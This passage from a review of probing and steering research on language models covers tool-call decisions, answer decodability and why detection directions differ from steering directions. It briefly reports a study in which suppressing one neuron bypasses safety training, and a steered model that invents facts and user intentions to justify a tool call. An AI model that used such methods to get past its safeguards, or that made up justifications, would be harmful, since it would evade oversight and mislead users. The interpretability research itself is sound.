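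They trained a separate probe at roughly every fourth layer and at nine positions, from the last token before the reasoning to the first token after it, using the model's own action as the label. Before the model had produced any reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. AUROC was lower when the model was about 5% of the way through its reasoning, then returned to nearly 1 by the end. The early probe's prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

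Esakkiraja and colleagues attribute the dip to uncertainty that the reasoning introduces. The dip could instead come from the choice of token position. The last token before the reasoning plays the same role in every example, whereas a position 5% of the way through the reasoning falls on a different word each time, which may make the states harder to separate.

To test whether the early signal affects the action, they computed the difference in means between states that preceded a tool call and states that did not. They added or subtracted this vector while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote. Each test used 100 unseen examples, all starting from the opposite action. The abstract gives flip rates of 7 to 79%, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on, the rates were:

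| Model | Benchmark | Call suppressed | Call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The effect usually grew with steering strength, but the effect of suppression in GLM on When2Call stayed between 9% and 11% when the strength tripled. A vector of similar length from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no actions, which is good evidence that the other flips did not come from general damage to the model.

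That control doesn't show whether the vector represents the choice or just promotes the token that opens a tool call, since a true-or-false vector wouldn't be expected to promote that token either. Two observations suggest that it does more than promote the token. Steering flipped Qwen's decision more often when Qwen reasoned first than when it answered immediately (18–29%), although promoting the opening token should work at least as well without reasoning. The reasoning also changed to fit the new action. When a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, the unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music, while the steered model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models judged how the reasoning had changed and agreed on 58 of Qwen's 62 induced calls on When2Call. In 53 of these, Qwen invented facts or user intentions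 to support the call.

The probes have no text-only baseline and no permuted-label control, and the missing text-only baseline matters more. In BFCL, examples that need a tool and examples that don't are drawn from different parts of the collection, so any difference in style between the parts would help a probe tell them apart. In When2Call, the list of tools may be empty, which rules out a call and is obvious from the text. The early signal might therefore represent whether a suitable tool is available. Steering along such a direction would also flip actions, by changing whether the model represents a suitable tool as available. The "Baby Shark" case fits this reading, since the steered model treated an unsuitable tool as suitable.

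### The final answer and the next mention

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examines how the word a model is about to write can affect probe results. A model that reasons through several candidate answers writes their names as it goes, so a probe that seems to recover the answer partway through may be recovering the name the model is about to write.

Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles with several candidates, each appearing once and in the same role. They kept the runs in which the model answered correctly and took the state just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, if the model had not yet named the right one. They trained two probes of the same design on this state, one to predict the candidate the model was about to name and the other its final answer. These two targets always differ, because the next candidate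 named is wrong and the final answer is right. Chance accuracy is also higher for the next mention, because a probe that has learned only to avoid the right answer has one fewer candidate to choose from.

| Model and task | States | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |
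| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 379 | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) |

The logical deduction row is weaker evidence because Han and colleagues had to include states that came after the answer was mentioned, as there were too few before it.

The final answer became readable in Qwen3.5-4B just before the model wrote it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, probe accuracy was at chance, 0.182. It rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. Probing only the last token before the answer would therefore have revealed almost nothing about when that answer became fixed, despite the high accuracy there.

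A low score could also mean that the probe is too weak to find an answer that the states encode. To check, Han and colleagues added the right candidate's own vector to the states and retrained the probe. On Qwen3.5-4B, a full dose raised accuracy to 0.975, a tenth of it gave 0.317, and about a thirtieth gave 0.249, compared with 0.221 for the unaltered states. The probe can therefore detect a faint signal along that direction, although on logical deduction it missed even the one-tenth dose. The model might still encode its answer along another direction.

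The order reversed in another setting. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and probed every position in its reasoning where the next option letter it mentioned differed from its final answer. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.628, while the probe for the next mention beat its baseline by only 0.230. The final answer was readable even before the model had referred to any option, when the probe beat the baseline by 0.402. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it was detecting the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

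This is the paper's best evidence for an early choice, but the MMLU probe combined the states of all positions up to the current one, so its success doesn't establish that a single state has a direction for the answer. The final answer is also an easier target than the next mention because it stays the same throughout a question. The model, task, positions and probe all differed from those in the DecisionDepth experiments. An attempt to vary the model and the task separately failed because the next-mention probes didn't train properly on DecisionDepth.

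Han and colleagues also tried steering but drew no causal conclusion from it. They moved states at layer 20 in the direction that most shifted the probe's prediction toward another candidate. Before looking at the main result, they required steering to change the answer when applied at the point where the model writes it. It changed none of 400 answers, so a failure to change answers by steering elsewhere would not show that they are insensitive to the probed direction.

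Han and colleagues then replaced the whole state before one candidate's name with the state before another's, a form of activation patching. The model wrote the other candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any replacement. They do not conclude from this that the next mention and the final answer are separate inside the model, because they had not fixed in advance how small a change would count as no change, and because the full state before a name is bound to contain that name.

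### Where the two papers conflict

The measurements are compatible. Esakkiraja and colleagues found their early signal at the last token before the reasoning, where the next token opens the reasoning rather than a tool call. The next token is therefore unlikely to explain the early scores. It may well explain the nearly perfect scores at the end of the reasoning, where the next token opens a tool call.

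Esakkiraja and colleagues call the early signal an encoded decision, but Han and colleagues argue that a readable answer, even one that dominates the next mention, is no evidence of when a model commits itself. Han and colleagues' argument is stronger if we consider only the probes. The steering results add evidence beyond the probes, but they would look much the same if the vector carried a judgement about the tools and later layers derived the decision from that judgement.

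Both findings can hold because tasks differ in how far the prompt alone determines the answer. On DecisionDepth, Llama-3.1-8B was right 17.8% of the time when it had to answer without reasoning, about the same as chance (17.9%), so a probe would be unlikely to find an answer before the reasoning starts. But the prompt often makes it obvious whether a listed tool fits a request.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that how well probes could predict a model's answer before it began reasoning varied by task across the same five models. They asked yes-or-no questions with the options A and B in random order and labelled each state by the meaning of the answer, so a probe could not succeed by detecting the letter. Just before the reasoning began, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and for judging social behaviour,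 and 0.81 to 0.96 for judging sentences about sport. It was 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most. This would be expected if the early signal depends on whether the model can work out an answer without writing anything down.

### When a choice becomes readable

A task with subtler choices gave a much weaker early signal with controls in place. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. The moments that called for speaking came from specially written scenarios, while many of the others came from ordinary dialogue, so a probe could have scored well by telling the two kinds of text apart. Mendi and Bent therefore compared choices within one family of conversations at a time. They also chose which layer to probe without using the test data, and tested the probe against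 a text-only baseline and permuted labels.

Before the reasoning, the probe had an AUROC of 0.664 and the text-only baseline had 0.631, a difference smaller than the uncertainty on either figure. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end. But in a version of the model that Mendi and Bent had trained to answer immediately, the probe predicted the choice from the prompt position with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text-only baseline.

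Mendi and Bent conclude that the reasoning model forms its decision late, whereas the direct classifier decides at the prompt. The flat stretch supports the first claim, since there was little sign of a decision for most of the reasoning. The two high scores are harder to interpret, because both could come from a state that is ready to produce a word. In the direct classifier, the next token after the prompt is the decision itself. At the end of the reasoning, the decision is about to follow, and the text may already contain it. A second probe for the next word could not separate this readiness from the decision, because the word and the choice always coincide here.

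The same study shows how readable the topic of a prompt can be. Mendi and Bent trained another probe to tell which of five kinds of contribution, such as a correction or a definition, the conversation called for. Its balanced accuracy was 0.506 before the reasoning and 0.335 after it. Probes trained on permuted labels reached about 0.29, which is a fairer baseline than the 0.20 expected by chance for five categories.

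The probes did not transfer to a different form of prompt. One trained on three-line excerpts performed near chance on complete conversations. New probes trained on complete conversations again predicted the choice far more accurately after the reasoning than before it. The complete conversations also contained a modest early signal of the choice beyond what could be predicted from the text, so the result for the excerpts does not show that the model never leans toward one choice in advance.

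### Needing a tool and calling one

A probe finds what its labels describe, which may be relevant to a decision without being the decision itself. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether a model needs a tool and whether it calls one. They counted a tool as necessary for a question if the model gave a wrong answer in at least one of ten attempts without it. Across four models, tool use did not match need on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. Qwen3-8B called a calculator needlessly on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to call one that it needed on 39.0%.

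Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict need and another to predict the call. Calls were readable at most layers and positions. Need was readable in the middle and later layers on arithmetic, and less so on TruthfulQA. For each question, they then compared the actual need, the need probe's prediction and the model's action. Most of the errors showed what they call a gap between knowing and doing, in which the probe predicted the need correctly but the model acted against it, often on questions where the probe was very confident.

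Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with six models in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. Their probes predicted from the prompt whether a model would fail without a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. The models still overused tools. For example, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Starting the model's reply with a sentence chosen based on the probe's output, such as one saying that it can solve the problem directly, cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

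"Knowing" may be too strong a word for this. The need probe is trained to predict the true need, while the model's actions have no comparable training, so the probe should be right more often. Arithmetic difficulty is also visible in the problem itself, as Cheng and colleagues note. A probe that detects long expressions and large numbers would predict failure well, even if the model never assessed its own ability. A text-only baseline using the number of digits and operations would show how much of the score these features account for. Sun, Liu and colleagues come closer to a matched comparison by reporting scores within each level of difficulty. These ranged from 0.83 to 0.96, so their probes do more than tell easy tasks from hard ones, though each level still mixes many kinds of task.

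The need probe reads something other than the decision, because the model often acts contrary to the need it indicates. The action probe follows the decision by construction, and steering along its direction corrected between 66% and 100% of the wrong actions, depending on the model, task and type of error. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, however, a call begins with one fixed token, so at the end of the prompt a probe for calling a tool is also a probe for whether the model writes that token next. The successful steering may therefore have changed the choice, the token or both. They did not steer along the need direction, on the grounds that no output shows what a model believes about its need, so their evidence about need remains correlational.

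## Why probing and steering find different directions

Cheng and colleagues corrected most of the wrong tool decisions in their experiments by steering along a probe's direction. Probe directions often steer much less well, even when the probe is almost perfectly accurate. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the one that best causes it the *detection-intervention gap*. Part of the gap comes from how classifiers handle noise, and part from how later layers respond to a state.

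### Filters and patterns

Suppose that two groups of states, such as those that precede complying and refusing, have different averages but the same Gaussian scatter around them. A covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes the scatter: how much each coordinate varies within a group, and how the coordinates vary together. If we score states with a direction $u$, the average scores of the two groups differ by $u\cdot v$, where $v=\mu_+-\mu_-$ is the difference in means. Within each group, the scores have standard deviation $\sqrt{u^{\top}\Sigma u}$. The groups overlap least when the first quantity is as large as possible relative to the second, which happens at

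$$w=\Sigma^{-1}v .$$

This is the direction of the best linear classifier. The inverse covariance reduces the weight of coordinates that vary a lot within the groups.

In a two-coordinate example with $\Sigma=\text{diag}(100,1)$ and $v=(10,1)$, the first coordinate differs by 10 between the groups and has a standard deviation of 10, while the second differs by 1 and has a standard deviation of 1. Each coordinate therefore separates the groups by one standard deviation, and the classifier should rely on both equally. It does so with $w=(0.1,1)$, whose cosine with $v$ is only about 0.20. As a probe, $w$ has an AUROC of 0.84. The difference in means, $v$, has an AUROC of 0.76 because its score, $10h_1+h_2$, depends almost entirely on the first coordinate.

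Adding $v$ as a steering vector moves each coordinate by one standard deviation and turns the average state of one group into the average state of the other. Scaled to the same length, $w$ is about $(1,10)$, so adding it moves the first coordinate by a tenth of a standard deviation and the second by ten standard deviations. Almost no natural state resembles the resulting state, so later layers may respond to it unpredictably.

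A probe can even give weight to a coordinate on which the groups don't differ. Let the first coordinate reflect both the choice and the length of the request, and let the second reflect length alone. With

$$v=(1,0),\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

the best classifier is $w=(10,-10)$. It subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the effect of length, which raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.99. Steering along $w$, however, would lower the length coordinate by as much as it raises the other.

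Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) described this problem for brain imaging, in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*. They distinguish a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal from the measurements, from a *pattern*, which shows how the measurements change with the signal. Multiplying a filter by the covariance $\Sigma_h$ of all the states, with both groups pooled, gives its pattern. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, apply this to the best classifier. If a share $\pi$ of the states belongs to the first group, then

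$$\Sigma_h w=\left(1+\pi(1-\pi)\,v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v\right)v .$$

The bracketed term is a single number, so the pattern of the best classifier points along the difference in means. In the example with two groups of equal size, this number is 1.5 and the pattern is $(15,1.5)$.

Park and colleagues' formula for the final state, $\lambda=\Sigma^{-1}D$, also uses a matrix to turn the probe into the steering vector. That matrix is an inverse covariance, which can make the formula look like the reverse of the one here, but their $\Sigma$ describes the unembedding rows, whereas the one here describes the states. In both settings, the probe and the steering vector coincide only in special cases.

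Neither a probe direction nor a steering vector is necessarily a decision direction, and which one is closer depends on which component of the activations is noisier. In the toy model, the ordinary answer format alone gave a difference in means of $(1,2,0)$, which mixes the token in the first coordinate with the choice in the second. Suppose that within each group the token coordinate has variance 0.1 and the choice coordinate has variance 2. The best classifier is then $(10,1,0)$, which is nearly a pure token direction. Steering along it raises the margin for complying by 24 in the ordinary format but lowers it by 16 in the reversed one, whereas steering along the difference in means raises the margin in both. If we swap the two variances, the classifier becomes $(0.5,20,0)$, which is a much purer decision direction than the difference in means.

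### Readable directions that later layers ignore

The argument so far uses only the distribution of the states, but the effect of a steering vector also depends on the layers that follow. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026), this effect is the product of three factors. A concept here is a set of tokens, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and the total probability of these tokens, $P$, measures how strongly the model expresses it.

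When a small addition $v$ changes the logits by amounts $\Delta z_t$, the softmax changes each token's probability by $p_t$ times the difference between $\Delta z_t$ and the average logit change, with each token weighted by its probability. Summing over the concept's tokens gives a covariance between the logit changes and a list $r$ that has a 1 for each of those tokens and a 0 for every other token. Any covariance is a product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

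$$\Delta P\approx\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\text{Corr}_p(r,Jv).$$

In this formula, $J$ converts a small change in the state into changes in the logits, and the subscript $p$ marks the weighting by probability. Shafran and Geva call the first factor *capacity*, which is near zero if later layers don't use $v$. The second, *responsiveness*, equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, which is 0.5 when the concept's tokens have half the probability and about 0.1 when they have 1%. The third, *alignment*, is high if the logits that rise are those of the concept's tokens.

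Shafran and Geva measured capacity, responsiveness and alignment for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They steered with difference-in-means vectors on 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the steering effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, steering could suppress the concept it was meant to promote. Capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 dimensions out of several thousand, depending on the model. Difference-in-means directions had 26% more capacity than probe directions.

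They then trained probes that could use only high-capacity directions. For each concept and layer, they averaged the output's sensitivity to each direction over sample texts, kept the 128 directions with the highest averages, and projected the probe back onto these after each training step. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Steering scores, which combine a language model's ratings of concept expression and fluency, rose by a median of 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. The restricted probes often steered about as well as the difference in means.

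This is good evidence for the causal part of the gap. An ordinary probe gains a little accuracy from directions that hardly affect the output, but including them in a steering vector wastes some of its length. High capacity alone doesn't make a direction decision-relevant, though, since an ordinary token direction near the output also has high capacity.

The third factor could be more useful for that purpose. If $r$ marks "Yes", a decision direction for complying should have positive alignment in the ordinary answer format and negative alignment in the reversed one. Shafran and Geva did not vary the format, but they found that alignment depends heavily on context. For each context, they computed the direction that would most promote a concept. In most of the models, the directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2.

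### Between the probe and the difference in means

A comparison between a probe and a difference in means can be unfair if one of them simply disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker addressed this by comparing steering vectors at equal disturbance of unrelated text. They also tested a whole family of directions between the two:

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}v .$$

When $\lambda$ is small, it changes the covariance little, so $w_\lambda$ is close to the best classifier. As $\lambda$ grows, the matrix in brackets approaches a multiple of the identity, and $w_\lambda$ approaches the difference in means. In the example with $\Sigma=\text{diag}(100,1)$, $\lambda=10$ gives the direction $(1,1)$, whose cosine with the difference in means is 0.77. Sadeghi and Becker state $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average variance per coordinate within the groups.

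They studied truthfulness, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA, and sentiment, using positive and negative Yelp reviews. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and the main tests used one layer slightly before the middle of each model. For every direction, they measured how much steering shifted the next-token probabilities on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They then compared the directions' effects, with each direction's steering strength set to produce the same average shift.

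In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probes had a $\lambda$ near $\tau$ and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. The best steering vectors had a $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$ and were much closer to the difference in means than the best probes were. In 59 of 60 cases across ten layers of each model, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference in means as the best probe was.

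The gap varied widely. In the main runs, Sadeghi and Becker probed and steered the model on different texts, so they repeated the experiment with matched texts. The table gives the steering effect of the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ as a multiple of the effect of the difference in means.

| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
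| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

For truthfulness in Gemma, the ratio rose above 1 mainly because the difference in means lost two thirds of its effect when the prompt no longer contained an instruction. For sentiment in Llama, the matched texts also moved the best probe from $\tau$ to $32\tau$. With the original sentiment texts, a direction between the two ends steered 27–56% better than the difference in means, but this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma when the texts matched.

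Much of the pattern fits the assumption that only the component along the difference in means affects behaviour. A direction's effect should then equal its cosine with the difference in means, multiplied by how much harder one can push along it before reaching the limit on disturbance. At the probe end of the family, these cosines were 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. The predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 or more in every case, but the predicted effects for Gemma were well below the measured ones.

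These results support the statistical account, with two reservations. First, $\Sigma$ had no inverse because there were fewer examples than dimensions, so the experiment could not include the true best classifier. Second, the experiment measured the steering effect for sentiment as the change in the odds of positive words relative to negative ones after "Overall, the experience was", so a vector that merely promoted the word "great" would have scored well.

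### Comparisons with differently built vectors

The cosine between a probe and a steering vector can be far lower than in the family above. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with three kinds of steering vector for four values that come up in questions about climate change, such as factual accuracy and social justice. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosines ranged from 0.01 to 0.09. Six of the twelve exceed 0.031, the paper's 95th percentile for random vectors, although Pan and colleagues regard the cosines as no higher than chance. All three cosines for factual accuracy are above 0.08.

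The probes and steering vectors were also built from different contrasts. Each probe learned to tell whether a question involved a value. The main steering vectors were computed by taking the model's states when it was prompted to adopt a persona that stressed the value, then subtracting its states under a neutral prompt on the same questions. A question can concern social justice without the model being about to argue for it, so the directions would probably differ even if probing and averaging always agreed when applied to the same data. These cosines are therefore weak evidence about the statistical cause of the gap.

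Pan and colleagues call the probe directions "causally inert", but their steering results on Llama-3.2-3B contradict this. A language model compared steered replies with unsteered ones and judged which emphasized the target value more. It chose the steered reply 55.5% of the time with probe vectors and 55.2% with persona vectors. Subtracting the average result for the three other values gives a specific effect of 5.8 percentage points for the probes and 5.9 for the persona vectors.

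The persona vectors did better, at 14.0 points, after a correction for their overlap. All four shared a large component, which Pan and colleagues interpret as a tendency to be opinionated. The correction stopped steering toward one value from also moving the state along the vectors for the others. The probe vectors overlapped little, so the same correction removed much less from them.

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, using the same states for probing and steering. Their prompts required models to begin each step with the marker "###" and a heading, such as "Reasoning" or "Code". They took the state at the marker, just before the model wrote the heading. In Llama-3.1-70B, a linear probe separated the two kinds of heading with an AUROC of 1.000.

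Chen and colleagues used each direction to suppress code calls on unseen maths problems. The model made 1.235 calls per problem with the probe direction and 0.235 with the difference in means. Dividing each coordinate of the difference in means by its variance, which moves it toward the best classifier, did not improve steering. Random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels did much worse.

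Here, a nearly perfect probe steers less well than a plain average. The next token at that position is the heading itself, so the average may represent the heading rather than the decision to call a tool. This could also explain the perfect AUROC. However, Chen and colleagues found that the vector still suppressed calls in a smaller Llama model when they renamed the code heading, which is evidence that it does more than make the word "Code" less likely.

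### Vectors that suppress what they detect

Steering with the difference in means can itself have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed the difference in means at the output of each attention head in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They did this for five concepts, including short-sightedness in decisions and willingness to accept correction. Some of the resulting vectors separated texts with and without the concept very well, yet adding them made the model express the concept less, and subtracting them made it express the concept more.

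Earlier studies had found such reversals on a minority of prompts, mostly with vectors that separated the groups poorly. Torop and colleagues found them on average across prompts, with vectors that separated the groups well. A sign error in the data would not explain this, because the vectors point toward texts that contain the concept.

Suppose, for example, that a state $(a,b)$ has a margin for complying of $3a-b$, and that complying states average $(1,1)$ and refusing states $(-1,-1)$. The second coordinate predicts the choice as well as the first, and its mean is higher in complying states, but increasing it lowers the margin. Adding the full difference in means, $(2,2)$, raises the margin by 4 because the first coordinate outweighs the second. A head that partly counteracts the others could therefore produce an inverted vector even if the residual stream as a whole does not. Torop and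 colleagues don't establish that this is the cause.

Torop and colleagues found a way to recognise inverted vectors without generating text. They steered one head and measured the effect on later heads whose own vectors also detected the concept. Ordinary vectors moved the later heads' outputs toward the concept, whereas inverted ones moved them away from it. They used this test to correct the signs in a well-known method that steers the heads with the most accurate detectors. The correction improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

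These vectors are directions in a head's output space, and each corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. A matrix maps the head's output to its contribution to the stream, so adding a vector to the output adds the transformed vector to the stream. The detection score uses only the head's output, which has far fewer dimensions than the stream. The finding shows that a vector that detects well can still have the wrong sign for steering.

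### When the two directions agree

The formula $w=\Sigma^{-1}v$ implies that the best classifier $w$ points along the difference in means $v$ if the states scatter equally in every direction. More generally, this holds if $v$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, so that multiplying by $\Sigma$ only changes its length. In the first example, $v=(10,0)$ would give $w=(0.1,0)$, and the cosine between them would be 1.

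A high cosine can also come from how the researcher trains the probe. Many probes are logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights. A very strong penalty keeps the weights near zero, where the gradient of the training loss is proportional to the difference in means if the two groups are the same size. The probe then points in nearly the same direction as the difference in means, whatever the covariance.

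A good detector sometimes steers well too. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, the best probes for sentiment with the original texts had 0.99 to 1.11 times the steering effect of the difference in means. The researchers also computed directions that distinguished factual questions a model failed to answer correctly in six attempts from those it got right at least once. Steering toward the first group should make the model more willing to say that it doesn't know. On questions where the model had given uncertain wrong answers, the probe direction raised the rate of "I don't know" replies by 28 percentage points in Qwen, compared with 30 for the difference in means. In Gemma, both raised it by 18 points. In Llama, the probe direction did worse, raising it by 32 points compared with 44 for the difference in means.

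Galeone and colleagues also cite Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), who found single neurons that detect harmful prompts about as well as a dedicated safety classifier. In each of seven models, suppressing one such neuron was enough to bypass the safety training.

A probe and a difference in means use the same states and labels, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that either direction is decision-relevant. If the data has a single answer format, both directions can contain the same token component.

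### Invented entities and the cosine of 0.12

Gemma 2 2B often makes up an answer when asked about something that doesn't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. Galeone and colleagues used 50 questions about invented entities and 50 about real ones to study whether the model detects that an entity is invented and, if so, why it doesn't refuse to answer.

From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples. Much of the difference may already be in the names, because the length of the name's input embedding alone classified 83% of the questions correctly. Galeone and colleagues point out that one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. This makes familiarity a better explanation than invented-sounding names, although obscure names are also rarer in the training text. The probe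 detects something that should affect whether the model refuses, but its accuracy doesn't show that it detects a decision to refuse.

The cosine of 0.12 doesn't involve this probe. Galeone and colleagues built both directions in that comparison as differences between averages of unembedding rows:

| Direction | Tokens it promotes | Tokens it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
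| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

Both are token directions, and they have three tokens in common. "I" is on the promoted side of both, "The" is on the lowered side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. The effect of this overlap is easy to estimate with some arithmetic, which is the present author's and not the paper's. Suppose all the rows have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. Each token has a weight of $\pm1/5$ in the detection direction and $\pm1/4$ in the refusal direction, so the dot product is

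$$\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{20}}_{\text{I}}+\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{20}}_{\text{The}}-\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{20}}_{\text{It}}=\tfrac{1}{20}.$$

The squared lengths of the two directions are $10/25=0.4$ and $8/16=0.5$, which gives

$$\cos=\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.4\times0.5}}\approx0.11 .$$

This shows that the choice of tokens alone could produce a cosine of about 0.12. It doesn't prove that the overlap produced it, because real unembedding rows are neither orthogonal nor equal in length. A simple test would be to drop the three shared tokens and recompute the cosine.

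The overlap also weakens Galeone and colleagues' argument that pretraining establishes the gap. They infer this from finding similar cosines in four models (0.12 to 0.20) and almost identical values in Gemma before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200). But they used the same token lists each time, so the overlap was the same too. The Gemma values show only that tuning barely changed the relevant rows.

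A second comparison replaced the token-based detector with the difference in means between states for invented and real entities. The new detector had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction, and steering along the new detector reduced refusals. The refusal direction still depends on chosen tokens, even though this detector does not. Most content in the residual stream has a low cosine with output rows, so a value near zero is expected for almost any direction computed from states.

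The title also overstates the failure of control. When Galeone and colleagues steered with the token-based detection direction at layers 20 to 25, invented answers fell from about 70% to about 40%, and the model refused none of the real questions. They then rotated this direction toward the refusal direction:

$$d_\theta=\cos\theta\;d_{\text{detect}}+\sin\theta\;d_{\perp},$$

where $d_\perp$ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction, scaled to length one. A rotation of 15° raises the cosine with the refusal direction from 0.12 to about 0.37. On a separate, harder set of questions, steering with the rotated vector raised refusals from 40% to 73% for entities with obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones such as a "Treaty of Valmora". It caused one false refusal among 55 real questions.

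These large effects don't show that the rotation helped, because Galeone and colleagues compared the rotated vector only against no steering on the harder set. Their earlier test compared angles on 20 invented entities, of which the model refused 17 with no rotation, 18 at 15° and 16 at 90°. They acknowledge that this test was too small to distinguish the angles.

Removing the detection component near the end of the model barely changed the probability of the predicted next token, "Nor" for Norlandia. The model may still use the information, because removing one such direction can leave the same information readable along others. The two detectors, one from tokens and one from states, both separated the groups almost perfectly, even though their cosine with each other was only 0.11. At that depth there are also hardly any later layers left to use the information.

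Galeone and colleagues found that a low cosine doesn't predict poor steering. Their comparison case was whether the model wraps JSON in code-fence marks. They subtracted the row for the fence mark from the row for an opening brace, and the resulting direction both detected this behaviour and controlled it completely. Yet the difference in means for the same behaviour was nearly orthogonal to that direction, just as it was for invented entities. A small Llama model had a cosine of 0.20 and refused every invented entity without steering.

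One proposed functional test is whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects it. The JSON direction had an AUROC near 1, while the refusal direction reached only about 0.7 on invented entities. Passing this test is not evidence that a direction is a decision direction. In the JSON case, the two possible replies start with an opening brace and a fence mark, so near the output the difference between those tokens' unembedding rows will both predict which reply is coming and change it.

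## Steering with the token part removed

A researcher can test whether a steering vector does more than promote tokens by removing its token component and steering with the rest. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* credits an early version of this test to Todd and colleagues (2024). They identified "function vectors", which represent tasks a model learns from examples in its prompt, and tested how much effect these vectors had beyond promoting particular output tokens.

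### The procedure

Take a steering vector $v$ that moves a model from one answer to another. The researcher subtracts its projection $Pv$ onto the span of the answer tokens' effective unembedding rows and restores the original length:

$$v_{\text{rem}}=\lVert v\rVert\,\frac{v-Pv}{\lVert v-Pv\rVert}.$$

The rescaling rules out a shorter vector as the cause of a weaker result. The researcher repeats this at several layers, rebuilding $v$ at each one, and tests on prompts that weren't used to build it.

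The results need three controls. Steering with the token direction alone, scaled to the same length as the steering vector, shows how much of a change that direction can produce at that layer. Steering with a random vector of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from general disturbance. The third control, a *logit bias*, adds a constant $\beta$ to the target token's logit and changes nothing inside the model. If the model always picks its most probable token, the bias switches the answer whenever $\beta$ is larger than the gap between the highest logit and the target's, so the comparison is fair only if $\beta$ matches the logit shift that the steering vector causes.

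The possible results are as follows, assuming that the complete vector switches the answer and a random one doesn't:

| Token part removed | Token direction alone | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | The effect depends on what later layers do with the vector |
| Fails | Works | The vector pushes directly on the chosen tokens |
| Works | Works | Either route can switch the answer, and the vector doesn't need its token part |
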